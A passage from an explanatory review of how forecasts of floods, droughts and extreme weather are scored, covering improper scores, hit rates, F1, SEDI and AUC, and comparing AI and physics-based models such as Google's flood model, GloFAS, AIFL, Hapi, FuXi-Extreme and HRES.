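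Forecasters who give probabilities face the same dilemma. A common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a river has a 10% chance of flooding each day, and three forecasters each pick one probability and give it every day.

| Forecast | Brier score, all days | Brier score, flood days only |
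|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.01 |

When all days are scored, the forecaster who states the true probability has the best score. The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters can't expect to improve their score by stating a probability they don't believe. When only flood days are scored, the alarmist who overstates the probability does better, because the best forecast for those days would have been 100% and the score leaves out the nine days in ten when she was wrong.

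Giving flood days extra weight, instead of dropping the other days, causes a milder version of the problem. If each flood day counts nine times as much as an ordinary day, the forecast that scores best for this river is 50%, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. Lerch and colleagues cite Gneiting and Ranjan's general result that if the weight w(y) depends on the outcome y and g(y) is the true probability density, the forecast density that scores best is proportional to w(y)g(y). A forecaster can therefore calculate how much to exaggerate.

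Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes in which one-third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it. An "extremist" knew the same but always added 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's error is almost four times as large overall but smaller for the highest outcomes. The dilemma weakens as outcomes become more predictable. An honest forecaster who can predict most floods will already forecast high levels on those days, so exaggerating would improve the score little and may overshoot. The problem is worst for events that are much harder to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

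It also appears in real economic forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose parameters could change over time did best. When they scored only the quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, a simpler model did better. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

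Their remedy is to score every case. Researchers who want to emphasise extremes can use weighted scores that remain proper. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, gives the same advice and suggests evaluating both how well forecasters predict whether a threshold will be crossed and how well they predict the values beyond it.

### Errors on flood days and hit rates quoted alone

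RMSE on flood days is a common way to test forecasts of extremes, and it has the same flaw. Suppose a river reaches 5 m with probability 2% and 3 m with probability 8%, and otherwise stands at 1 m. The average level is 1.24 m, but the average on flood days is 3.4 m.

| Forecast issued every day | RMSE, all days (m) | RMSE, flood days only (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 m | 0.76 | 2.30 |
| 3.4 m | 2.29 | 0.80 |

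A forecaster who can't tell flood days from other days gets the lowest possible RMSE on flood days by forecasting 3.4 m every day, but this would put the town on permanent alert. The forecast of 1.24 m is correct on average but looks 2.16 m too low on flood days. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that merely sorting forecasts by outcome creates this apparent bias. Sorting them by forecast value avoids it, as Gupta and colleagues' results for the Pitten River showed.

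The choice of which days to score can change which model scores best. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with a physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the records that occurred. It forecast records more often than the AI models and raised more false alarms, which don't count when only observed records are scored. The AI models generally did better on weighted scores that also counted false alarms. For wind, *Beyond the record* (2026) found a similar reversal in the models' ranking by RMSE between all cases and observed records.

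The two kinds of score sometimes agree. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) describes RMSE on observed records as "not a proper measure", but this RMSE ranks the study's probabilistic forecasts of record heat in the same order as the other measures. The error on flood days also indicates how far off the forecast is likely to be when a flood comes, which is useful to know. It becomes misleading when researchers use it to choose the best model without checking what the models forecast on other days.

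The hit rate has the same problem for yes/no forecasts, because it too uses only the days on which the event happened. When Ferro and Stephenson's invented forecaster adds warnings at random, her hit rate rises from 0.55 to 0.64 while her SEDI falls from 0.71 to 0.55. The two-tail hit rate in the Florida water-level studies has the same weakness. In New South Wales, the official forecast had a much higher hit rate than the automated one (0.66 against 0.44), but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms, which the hit rate does not count.

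Reporting the false-alarm ratio with the hit rate gives a fairer picture, but setting targets for both can create another incentive. For its fire weather warnings, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims for a hit rate of at least 0.7 and a false-alarm ratio of at most 0.4 in each region each year. Taggart and colleagues consider a forecaster who, near the end of the year, is comfortably above the first target but has too many false alarms to meet the second. Her best strategy is then to warn only when dangerous fire weather is almost certain.

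## How are river-flood and drought forecasts scored in practice?

Researchers who evaluate flood forecasts mostly count hits, misses and false alarms for river flows that exceed a set return period, then summarise the counts with the F1 score. For droughts they more often use correlations, the equitable threat score or the area under the ROC curve. SEDI is still uncommon for either hazard. The counting rules can matter as much as the choice of score. Accepting forecasts that are up to two days early or late can produce much better results than requiring the exact day.

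### What counts as a forecast flood

A study of thousands of rivers needs a flood definition that works for all of them. Hydrologists usually take each year's highest flow at a site, fit an extreme-value distribution to those maxima, and read off the flow for the chosen return period. The lowest level in common use is the 1.5-year flow, which a river exceeds in two years out of three.

Researchers must also decide how close in time a forecast has to be to an observed flood to count as a hit. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, tested Google's global flood model and counted a hit if the forecast and observed flows crossed their thresholds within two days of each other. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, describe a flood model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and require both crossings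 to fall on the same day. Suppose a river has ten floods and a model issues nine flood forecasts: four on the right day, three a day or two off, and two with no flood anywhere near. The model scores seven hits under the two-day rule and four under the same-day rule.

| Matching rule | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
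| Within two days | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The tolerance removes the double penalty for a slightly mistimed peak. It barely helps random forecasts of rare floods, since a five-day window covers only 1.4% of a year. But it works in both directions, so a forecast also counts as a hit if its predicted date is two days after the flood arrives, even though anyone who planned around that date would have been unprepared.

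F1, of which F1-SEDI is a two-tail version, is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate, which these studies call recall. In terms of the contingency table,

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

F1 and the CSI, which rank forecasts in the same order, can both be calculated without the number of correct negatives. This is convenient when scoring uses a timing window, because there is no obvious way to count the floods that didn't happen. SEDI does require that number, to calculate the false-alarm rate.

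When a model forecasts as many floods as occur, F1 equals the hit rate, so it usually falls towards zero as floods get rarer. Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues (2026), in *Hapi*, therefore use F1 only to compare models at the same return period. They also like it because it balances misses against false alarms without requiring them to choose a cost ratio. F1 implicitly sets that ratio to one, since an extra miss lowers it exactly as much as an extra false alarm.

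Some studies average F1 over several return periods. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) does this for return periods from 1.5 to 20 years when it compares its river model with another AI model, RiverMamba. A single average can hide a large drop in F1 for rarer floods. At three days ahead, Zhang and colleagues' model has an F1 of 0.80 for 1.5-year floods and 0.39 for 20-year floods, and its average over five return periods in that range is 0.62.

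### Google's model and the Global Flood Awareness System

The best-known large evaluation, which Nearing and colleagues released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024, compared Google's model with version 4 of the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). Google's model is a neural network trained on the records of 5,680 river gauges. GloFAS, which ECMWF runs for the European Union's Copernicus emergency service, simulates the physics of runoff and river flow.

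Nearing and colleagues tested the network at gauges and in years that it had not seen in training. They calculated return periods separately for each model and for the observations, so that a model whose flows were always too low could still get a hit. This has much the same purpose as recalibration, although it doesn't force the number of forecast floods to match the number observed. For estimates of the current day's flow, the share of gauges where Google's model had a better F1 was:

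| Return period | Google's model better | Better or equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 65% |
| 2 years | 70% | 73% |
| 5 years | 60% | 73% |
| 10 years | 49% | 76% |

In the last row, the two models tie at 27% of gauges, which makes the result look weaker than it is. The data run from 1984 to 2021, so even a complete record contains only about four 10-year floods. With so few events, two models can easily get the same F1, including an F1 of zero.

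For 1-, 2- and 5-year floods, Google's forecasts five days ahead had F1 scores at least as high as those of GloFAS's estimates for the current day. Nearing and colleagues could not compare the two at longer range because the archive of past GloFAS forecasts did not yet cover the whole year. Google's model had similar precision on 5-year floods to GloFAS's on 1-year floods, and a higher hit rate. Comparing these scores across return periods is usually unwise, but this comparison puts Google's model at a disadvantage because both scores tend to fall as floods get rarer.

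The two models were not tested on equal terms. GloFAS's developers had calibrated it at 1,144 of the gauges used in the evaluation, an advantage Google's model did not have. But Google's model used satellite and gauge-based rainfall estimates that GloFAS did not use directly.

The scores were still low in absolute terms. For 5-year floods, Google's average F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the South West Pacific, and GloFAS's ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe.

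In a newer comparison, Taccari and colleagues tested their own model, AIFL, against Google's at 1,218 gauges for 2021–2024. Google's model had a median Kling–Gupta efficiency of 0.68, against 0.64 for AIFL, and did better at 57% of the gauges. Kling–Gupta efficiency covers the whole range of flows, so these results don't show which model forecasts floods better.

### Whose threshold?

Taccari and colleagues did publish flood scores for AIFL alone, which show how much the scores depend on the threshold applied to the model. They tested AIFL at 2,003 gauges from January 2021 to September 2024, using weather forecasts one day ahead. In one version of the test, a flood counted as forecast if AIFL's predicted flow exceeded the model's own return level, calculated from a long simulation. In the other, the predicted flow had to exceed the return level calculated from the gauge record.

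| Return period | Hit rate, own threshold | Hit rate, gauge threshold | False-alarm ratio, own threshold | False-alarm ratio, gauge threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 2 years | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 20 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

AIFL appears cautious and reliable when scored with its own thresholds. With the gauge thresholds, it detects more floods, but more than half of its warnings are false. Taccari and colleagues prefer the model's own thresholds for operational use, because forecasters issue warnings when the model exceeds its own calibrated levels. They acknowledge that the high precision obtained this way is partly an artefact of the method.

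The study gives AIFL a precision of 1.00 for 10-year floods with its own thresholds, but a model that never forecasts such a flood would also have no false alarms. The figures are probably medians across gauges rather than pooled counts, since the 20-year row for gauge thresholds has a hit rate of zero but a precision of 0.12, which a single contingency table could not produce.

AIFL catches fewer 10-year floods with its own thresholds than with gauge-based ones, which is also puzzling. Taccari and colleagues report that its own 10- and 20-year levels average about 90% of the gauge-based ones, and lower thresholds should produce more warnings. They attribute the false alarms with gauge-based thresholds to the model predicting extremes too high, but elsewhere say it predicts peaks too low. Publishing the frequency bias for both sets of thresholds would help settle this.

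Storm Henk, which flooded parts of Belgium in January 2024, shows the effect on a single river. At Straimont, the flow peaked at 56.5 cubic metres a second, just above the 5-year level of 55.1. The day before, AIFL forecast a peak of 55.5, which exceeded that level by less than 1% and counted as a hit. Six days ahead, it had forecast a peak of about 50, which gave useful notice of high water but would have been a miss against the gauge's 5-year level.

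AIFL's own flood thresholds are unusually low at this gauge. The storm was at least a 20-year flood by AIFL's thresholds, but close to a 5-year flood by those from the gauge record. AIFL forecast about 70 cubic metres a second for the next day, and the river reached 53. That forecast was a false alarm for a 5-year flood under both sets of thresholds, but it was a false alarm for a 20-year flood only under AIFL's.

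### SEDI applied to river floods

Zhang and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory used SEDI alongside F1 to test their AI model, Hapi. They divided the United States into cells about 5 km across and compared forecasts with a reference simulation for each of 414,795 cells from January to the start of November 2024. Each cell on each day was one case, which makes about 125 million cases at each forecast range.

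One evaluation compared Hapi with GloFAS, RiverMamba and persistence, which always forecasts that tomorrow will be like today. Persistence scores surprisingly well when each day counts separately. In a six-day flood, it misses the first day, catches the next five, and raises one false alarm when the flood ends. Its F1 is 0.83, even though it never warns of a flood before it starts.

Persistence scored almost the same, 0.84, for 1.5-year floods one day ahead. For 100-year floods it scored 0.470, just above Hapi's 0.468. These scores give persistence credit for floods already under way, but Nearing and colleagues' rule does not, because it matches the times when flows cross the threshold.

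Persistence helps less three days ahead. The SEDI values below are calculated from the published precision, hit rates and average daily number of flooded cells. They agree with Zhang and colleagues' values for Hapi at the two ends of the range.

| Return period | Flooded cells per day | F1: persistence | F1: GloFAS | F1: Hapi | SEDI: persistence | SEDI: GloFAS | SEDI: Hapi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
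| 1.5 years | 7,883 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 5 years | 689 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 20 years | 126 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 100 years | 36 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Both F1 and SEDI rank Hapi first in every row, and SEDI also makes it possible to compare the rows. Hapi's F1 falls by about three-quarters from the top row to the bottom, as it would for almost any model. Its SEDI falls from 0.93 to 0.72, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that Hapi is less skilful at forecasting rarer floods.

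SEDI can drift downwards even when the link between forecasts and observations stays equally strong, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the link weakens for rarer floods. But the hit rates do support that conclusion. From 1.5-year to 5-year floods, flooded cells become 11 times rarer and Hapi's hit rate falls from 0.78 to 0.60. From 20-year to 100-year floods, they become only 3.5 times rarer, but the hit rate falls from 0.37 to 0.21. If the link were equally strong throughout, the hit rate would have fallen by a smaller proportion in the second step than in the first.

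The scores in the bottom row are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues resampled the year in 30-day blocks and found no significant difference in either score between Hapi and GloFAS, or between Hapi and persistence, for 50- and 100-year floods three days ahead. Thirty-six flooded cells a day add up to nearly 11,000 cases, but these may come from only a few storms. The 100-year level is also an extrapolation from 44 years of simulated flows.

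Hapi had a significantly better F1 score than RiverMamba in all 21 combinations of return period and forecast range, but a significantly better SEDI in only six, all for 1.5- and 2-year floods. RiverMamba had the higher SEDI in three of the other combinations.

The likely reason is that SEDI penalizes false alarms less than F1 does when floods are very rare. For 100-year floods one day ahead, Hapi's F1 is 0.47 and RiverMamba's is 0.15, while Hapi's SEDI is about 0.85. A model with RiverMamba's F1 could match that SEDI by detecting half of the flooded cells and issuing about six warnings per flooded cell. Recalibrating the forecasts would show whether RiverMamba ranks the risk as well as Hapi or just warns more often, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

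Recalibration might also help Hapi against persistence. Hapi had a lower SEDI than persistence only for 20-, 50- and 100-year floods one day ahead. There it forecast only 70–75% as many flooded cells as there were, whereas persistence forecasts almost exactly the right number by construction.

### Different winners on average error

Ranking the same forecasts by average error gives a quite different order. Three days ahead, GloFAS has the lowest RMSE, at 47 cubic metres a second, followed by RiverMamba at 70, Hapi at 90 and persistence at 110. But Hapi has the highest F1 at every return period, and RiverMamba has the lowest.

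Large rivers explain much of the difference. A 5% error on the Mississippi outweighs a complete miss on a creek. In the flood table, however, each cell counts equally, and 82% of the cells drain less than 500 square kilometres. When Zhang and colleagues calculated NSE separately for each cell, Hapi's three-day-ahead forecasts beat those of GloFAS in 79% of cells, though someone responsible for a large river might still choose GloFAS.

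Hapi also had two advantages in this test. First, it was given a reconstruction of the weather that actually occurred during the forecast period, while GloFAS used weather forecasts. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the results as potential skill. Second, the reference for all the flood scores was GloFAS's own reconstruction of past river flow, which Hapi was trained to reproduce.

One day ahead, Hapi had a median NSE of 0.16 against 3,881 real gauges, compared with 0.90 against the reconstruction. GloFAS had 0.08 against the gauges. A hit in the flood table means that Hapi's forecast matched a simulation, and the gauge results suggest that the simulation often represents the river poorly.

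### How common is SEDI?

Hapi is unusual among river-flood models in reporting SEDI. The score is more common in work on heavy rain, which causes many floods. *PARDIG* uses it for satellite rainfall estimates, where it stays above 0.55 at rates up to 25 mm an hour, and *DPSformer* lists it beside the hit rate, false-alarm ratio and frequency bias for heavy-rain forecasts. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* uses the name SEDI for a different score, the two-tail hit rate.

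Lavaysse, Vogt and Pappenberger (2015), in *Early warning of drought in Europe using the monthly ensemble system*, scored drought forecasts one month ahead with the extreme dependency score (EDS), a forerunner of SEDI, and with the hit rate, the false-alarm ratio and the equitable threat score. They cite Ferro and Stephenson's 2011 paper in support of the EDS, although that paper recommends replacing it with the EDI or SEDI.

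Their choice did little harm, because they set each threshold so that the forecasts contained as many droughts as the observations. They defined drought by the SPI for a single month, with cut-offs of −1 and −1.5. ECMWF's forecasting system produces many possible versions of the coming month, and they tried ten ways to turn these into a yes-or-no forecast of drought. Rules based on the drier versions worked better than the average or the median. At best, these rules caught 40% of droughts, whereas random forecasts would catch about 16% of those below the milder cut-off.

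Lavaysse and colleagues did not score forecasts of extreme drought (SPI below −2). Such months make up about 2.3% of the record, so 20 years of past forecasts contain only five or six at each place.

### Why droughts are harder to score

Droughts can last for months or years, so even a long record contains few separate ones. A 32-year record has 64 half-year periods, of which 16 count as droughts if the threshold is the driest 25%, but only one or two if it is an index below −2. Starting a new six-month period every month raises the number of periods to nearly 400, but neighbouring periods share five months of data.

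Slow change also makes persistence a strong reference forecast. A forecast that next month will be like this one catches five months of a six-month drought, just as a daily persistence forecast catches five days of a six-day flood. It misses the first month, which is the one a farmer or reservoir manager would most like to know about.

Skill can also come from rain that has already fallen. In *How good is my drought index?*, Shyrokaya, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) evaluated forecasts of drought indices that cover up to 24 months. When the index covered more months than the forecast, they filled in the earlier months from past weather data, as a real forecaster would. For a 12-month index forecast one month ahead, 11 months are already known. If monthly totals are independent and equally variable, someone who assumes average rain for the last month will get a correlation of √(11/12),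 or about 0.96, with the true index. Such a forecast is useful for describing a drought in progress, but its high score is weak evidence that the forecaster can predict rain.

### Droughts in rivers worldwide

García-Gamero, Cammalleri and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting hydrological drought at global scale*, avoid this problem by using only forecast months in the index. They tested the seasonal river forecasts behind GloFAS for 1991–2022, using an index of how far average flow over one, three or six months departs from normal. They defined drought as an index below −0.67, which corresponds to the driest quarter of a normal distribution.

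For the six-month index, the equitable threat score averaged 0.30 across the world's rivers, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If droughts occurred in a quarter of cases and the system forecast them equally often, that score would correspond to a hit rate of 0.60, compared with 0.25 for random forecasts, and a SEDI of 0.63. An event this common does not push the equitable threat score towards zero, so SEDI would add little. SEDI would be more useful if García-Gamero and colleagues had also scored severe droughts.

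They made most of their comparisons with correlation instead. It averaged 0.81 for the one-month index and just over 0.6 for the six-month one. Their reference forecast was persistence, meaning the flow index for the month before the forecast began. On average, the forecasts beat persistence at every range, but the margin varied widely. The forecasts raised the correlation by up to 0.5 in the far north in spring and summer, when snow and ice melt, but added little around the Tropic of Cancer in the same seasons.

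Forecasts were generally better in seasons when a river normally runs low, which is encouraging because drought tends to do more harm then. But García-Gamero and colleagues checked the forecasts against a simulation, as Zhang and colleagues did for floods. The same river model produced both the forecasts and the reference, so any errors in how it represents a catchment's water storage would appear in both and not lower the scores. They also left out about 23% of grid cells, mostly deserts and rivers that are often dry, because their index can't detect a drought where the flow is normally close to zero.

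### Areas under the curve

Seasonal forecasts usually give a probability of drought, and researchers often score them with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen drought received a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen non-drought. It is 0.5 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. The AUC covers every possible warning level, so researchers don't have to choose one.

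Cerato, Bellomo and von Hardenberg (2025), in *Summer Drought Predictability in the Euro-Mediterranean Region in Seasonal Forecasts*, used the AUC and four other measures to score six forecasting systems and a combination of the six. Their index subtracts estimated evaporation from rainfall over June, July and August, and they defined a drought as a value below −0.8. They scored forecasts issued from the start of March to the start of June.

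The combined system had skill over the widest area, up to one month before summer began. All the systems did better in southern Europe than in the north, where summer drought depends more on rain, which is harder to predict than temperature. Cerato and colleagues evaluated the combined system over only 26 summers, and about a fifth of summers qualify as droughts, so the AUC at each place is based on roughly five droughts.

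AUC by severity is available for one small basin in southern Italy. Lahkim-Bennani and Bonaccorso, in *An early warning indicator of hydrological drought for enhancing reservoir operation rules*, combined rainfall and soil moisture into one index and tested how well it identified low river flow:

| River-flow index at or below | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.93 |
| −1.5 | 0.96 |
| −2 | 0.99 |

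These values are for a lead time of zero, so they measure whether the index recognises a drought in the current period. They do not show that the worst droughts are the easiest to forecast. The soil moisture and river flow came from the same computer model. In a version with satellite soil moisture and observed flow, the combined index was only slightly better than one based on rainfall alone. The value of 0.99 must depend on very few cases, since an index of −2 or below is rare by definition.

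A forecaster can also have a high AUC and still issue poor warnings. The hydrologist whose risk ratings are two standard deviations higher on flood days than on other days has an AUC of 0.92, but when she issues 100 warnings for 100 floods in 10,000 days, she catches only 32. This problem shows up in her precision, as it did in the false-alarm ratio of Finley's tornado forecasts. Lahkim-Bennani and Bonaccorso also report precision, which averages 0.81 across warning levels for their index.

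### What a warning level leaves out

Threshold-based scores suit floods and droughts because the response to them often starts at a set level. Zhang and colleagues prioritize F1 over average error for this reason, since the forecaster either warns or doesn't at a given return period.

Using several return periods recovers some of the information about depth. A forecast above the 2-year level but below the 20-year level indicates a wet field rather than a serious flood, but a town couldn't use it to decide how high to build a barrier. Taccari and colleagues warn that AIFL's peak flows should not be read as physical amounts without correction, even where its warnings are sound.

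How much a flood's duration affects the score depends on what researchers count as a case. A ten-day flood has ten times the weight of a one-day flood if each day is a case, but the same weight if each crossing of the threshold is a case. Counting crossings also gives a model full credit for forecasting one day of flooding when the flood lasts ten. For droughts, a monthly index below −1 can mean a single dry month or the sixth in a row.

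Damage is less directly related to the score, because the same shortage of rain affects different people at different times. Shyrokaya and colleagues note that indices covering short periods are related to immediate effects such as wildfires, and those covering long periods to slower effects such as dying forests. They combined the accuracy of index forecasts with earlier research on which indices best matched reports of drought damage. The results suggested that, in some regions and seasons, effects on farming and water supply in the United Kingdom, and on farming and river transport in Germany, could be predictable up to six months ahead. They inferred this from two separate relationships; a direct test would count how often forecast damage occurred.

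## What do the scores show about AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather?

AI weather models that issue a single forecast tend to predict extremes too rarely. They therefore often do worse than physics-based models on scores that depend on how often a model forecasts the event, including SEDI when the forecasts haven't been recalibrated. Recalibration removes most of the gap. For record heat, newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts have beaten the leading physics-based system. Most of these comparisons use HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, as the physics-based benchmark.

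### FuXi-Extreme

*FuXi-Extreme*, from Fudan University in Shanghai, helped bring SEDI into machine-learning weather research in 2023. The researchers started with FuXi, an AI model that beat HRES on average error but produced maps that were too smooth, as models trained on squared error tend to do. They left FuXi unchanged and added a diffusion model to fill in finer detail on its maps. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture.

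They scored forecasts of rain, wind and temperature up to five days ahead in 2018. Because the CSI falls towards zero for extremes, they also used SEDI, with local percentiles as thresholds. The original FuXi's standing against HRES depended on the threshold:

| Percentile | FuXi against HRES on SEDI |
|---|---|
| 90th | better |
| 95th | better |
| 98th | about equal |
| 99.5th | worse |

The CSI showed the same pattern for rain. FuXi did better than HRES for small and moderate amounts but worse at 62.5 and 70 mm in six hours. FuXi-Extreme had the highest SEDI of the three models for all three variables. Its lead over FuXi was negligible at the 90th percentile and grew as the threshold rose.

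All the percentile thresholds came from ERA5, the data FuXi was trained on, so a model with weak peaks would exceed the highest thresholds too rarely. The paper does not report frequency bias, but FuXi may have fallen behind HRES more because its peaks were too weak than because it located extremes poorly. Some of FuXi-Extreme's advantage may also come from stronger peaks, since the detail it adds strengthens them.

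In 29 forecasts of five tropical cyclones, both FuXi models predicted the tracks better than HRES beyond two days. The ranking for intensity depended on the reference data. HRES did best when the forecasts were compared with IBTrACS, an archive of observed cyclones, but both FuXi models beat it when ERA5 was the reference. ERA5's cyclones are weaker than the observed ones, so it favours models that have learned to predict weak cyclones. The SEDI results also use ERA5 as the truth, and the paper doesn't repeat them with independent observations.

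### ExtremeCast's gains at day five

In 2024 Xu and colleagues combined three ways of strengthening extremes in their model, ExtremeCast. One is the asymmetric loss, which penalises underestimated extremes more heavily. Another is a diffusion model like FuXi-Extreme's. The last is a step called ExBooster, which widens the range of values on a finished map. They tested different combinations on forecasts five days ahead:

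| Version | SEDI, temperature above 99.5th percentile | SEDI, wind above 99.5th percentile | Error in high quantiles of east–west wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.564 | 0.430 | −0.120 |
| Asymmetric loss | 0.622 | 0.516 | −0.079 |
| Loss and diffusion | 0.693 | 0.552 | −0.050 |
| All three | 0.711 | 0.606 | −0.012 |

The last column compares the highest values in the forecasts with the highest values in ERA5, wherever they occur. A negative number means the forecasts are too weak.

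Xu and colleagues describe SEDI as a hit rate but give no formula for it, and the code in their appendix covers only ExBooster. Their scores fit the 2011 index better. If the scores were hit rates, the plain model would have caught 43% of the strongest 0.5% of winds five days ahead, even though its strongest winds were clearly too weak. Under the 2011 formula, a recalibrated model would need to catch only about 11% of these winds to score 0.430, and 24% to score 0.606. For temperature, the equivalent rise is from 20% to 35%.

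But the forecasts were not recalibrated, so the gain could come from better placement of extremes, from forecasting them more often, or from both. ExBooster helps separate these explanations. It makes 50 copies of a map, adds random noise to each, and sorts all the values from lowest to highest. It then divides the sorted list into groups of 50, one for each map point. The windiest point gets the median of the highest group, the next windiest gets the median of the group below, and so on.

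ExBooster leaves the points on each map in the same order and uses no new information about the weather, but adding it to the other two changes raised SEDI for extreme wind from 0.552 to 0.606. The other changes probably worked partly in the same way. Across all six versions that Xu and colleagues tested, the smaller the underestimate of high winds, the higher the SEDI for extreme wind.

Forecasting extremes more often can by itself raise SEDI by this much. The hydrologist in the earlier example raised hers from 0.54 to 0.65 by issuing one warning per flood instead of 0.15. Stronger peaks are still useful to anyone who reads the forecasts as issued, but the gain doesn't show how much better ExtremeCast predicts where extremes will occur. Reporting the frequency bias of each version would have helped show this.

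ExtremeCast's average errors were close to those of the best AI models and lower than ECMWF's, so strengthening the extremes did not greatly reduce its overall accuracy. But the comparisons with other models use 2018, a year Xu and colleagues set aside for validation rather than final testing.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Studies disagree on whether AI or physics-based models forecast extremes better. Olivetti and Messori found in 2024 that AI models were marginally better than HRES on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2026 that physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Both studies scored only cases in which an extreme occurred. The different thresholds may explain some of the disagreement, since FuXi also beat HRES at lower thresholds but did worse than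 it at higher ones.

Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, tried to resolve the conflict by applying several scores to the same forecasts. They compared HRES with the AI models Pangu-Weather (Huawei), GraphCast (Google DeepMind) and Aurora (Microsoft). The test covered land outside Antarctica in 2022, with forecasts from one to ten days ahead. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and month from 1979 to 2017. They checked the forecasts against ECMWF's analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the time, which all four models also used as their starting point.

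The published rates can be used to calculate each model's CSI and SEDI. SEDI also requires the share of cases that were records, assumed here to be 0.1%.

| Record | Model | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | Frequency bias | CSI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| | GraphCast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| | Aurora | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
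| Cold | HRES | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| | GraphCast | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| | Aurora | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Wind | HRES | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| | GraphCast | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| | Aurora | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

HRES has the highest CSI and SEDI for all three kinds of record, and it would still have the highest SEDI if records made up 0.01% or 1% of cases. Pangu-Weather, which is not in the table, scores lowest on both.

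The frequency bias explains much of HRES's lead. For every 1,000 wind records that occurred, HRES forecast 994, and 377 of those forecasts (38%) were correct. Aurora forecast only 153, and 98 (64%) were correct. A user who acts on the raw forecasts and fears missed storms would be much better off with HRES, even though a larger share of Aurora's forecasts of wind records were correct.

Biegert and colleagues split one of their scores into two parts to see how informative each model's forecasts were, regardless of how often it forecast records. One part measures how well the forecasts distinguish more extreme cases from less extreme ones, and the other measures how much the forecast values need correcting. The four models scored similarly on the first part, though Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest. Most of the difference between the models came from the second part, which recalibration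 can reduce.

The ranking reverses under a squared error weighted towards extremes. At longer ranges, HRES does considerably worse on this score than all three AI models. However, the score penalises some false alarms more than equally large misses. For example, if a model forecasts 2 °C above the record and the temperature ends up 2 °C below it, the penalty is 12, but swapping the forecast and outcome reduces it to 4. False alarms account for 65% to 86% of HRES's total penalty, depending on the type of record. This makes the score a poor way to choose a model if a health service would rather have a false alarm than an unannounced heatwave.

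Another of the paper's scores recalibrates each model's forecasts before measuring their error beyond the record. This is probably the fairest test of how much useful information the forecasts contain. On this score, HRES no longer has a consistent lead. Aurora and GraphCast do better on cold records at medium and long range, Aurora does best on heat records ten days ahead, and the gaps between models for wind records shrink as forecasts reach further ahead.

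RMSE over all the forecasts and the recalibrated extreme-event score give fairly similar rankings of the best models, whereas HRES does better on the raw CSI and SEDI. HRES has a marginally lower mean squared error than the AI models one day ahead. At longer ranges, Aurora is the most accurate for temperature, followed by GraphCast.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same kind of recalibrated score to more weather variables, including rain and air pressure. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose, even up to record-breaking events. In the unrecalibrated SEDI results from 2023, by contrast, FuXi fell behind HRES at the highest percentile. The difference suggests that FuXi fell behind largely because its forecast peaks were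 too weak.

Both papers recalibrate and test on the same data, so their results show potential skill. Biegert and colleagues also warn that their choice of truth slightly favours HRES, and that their uncertainty intervals are probably too narrow because they treat neighbouring places and times as independent.

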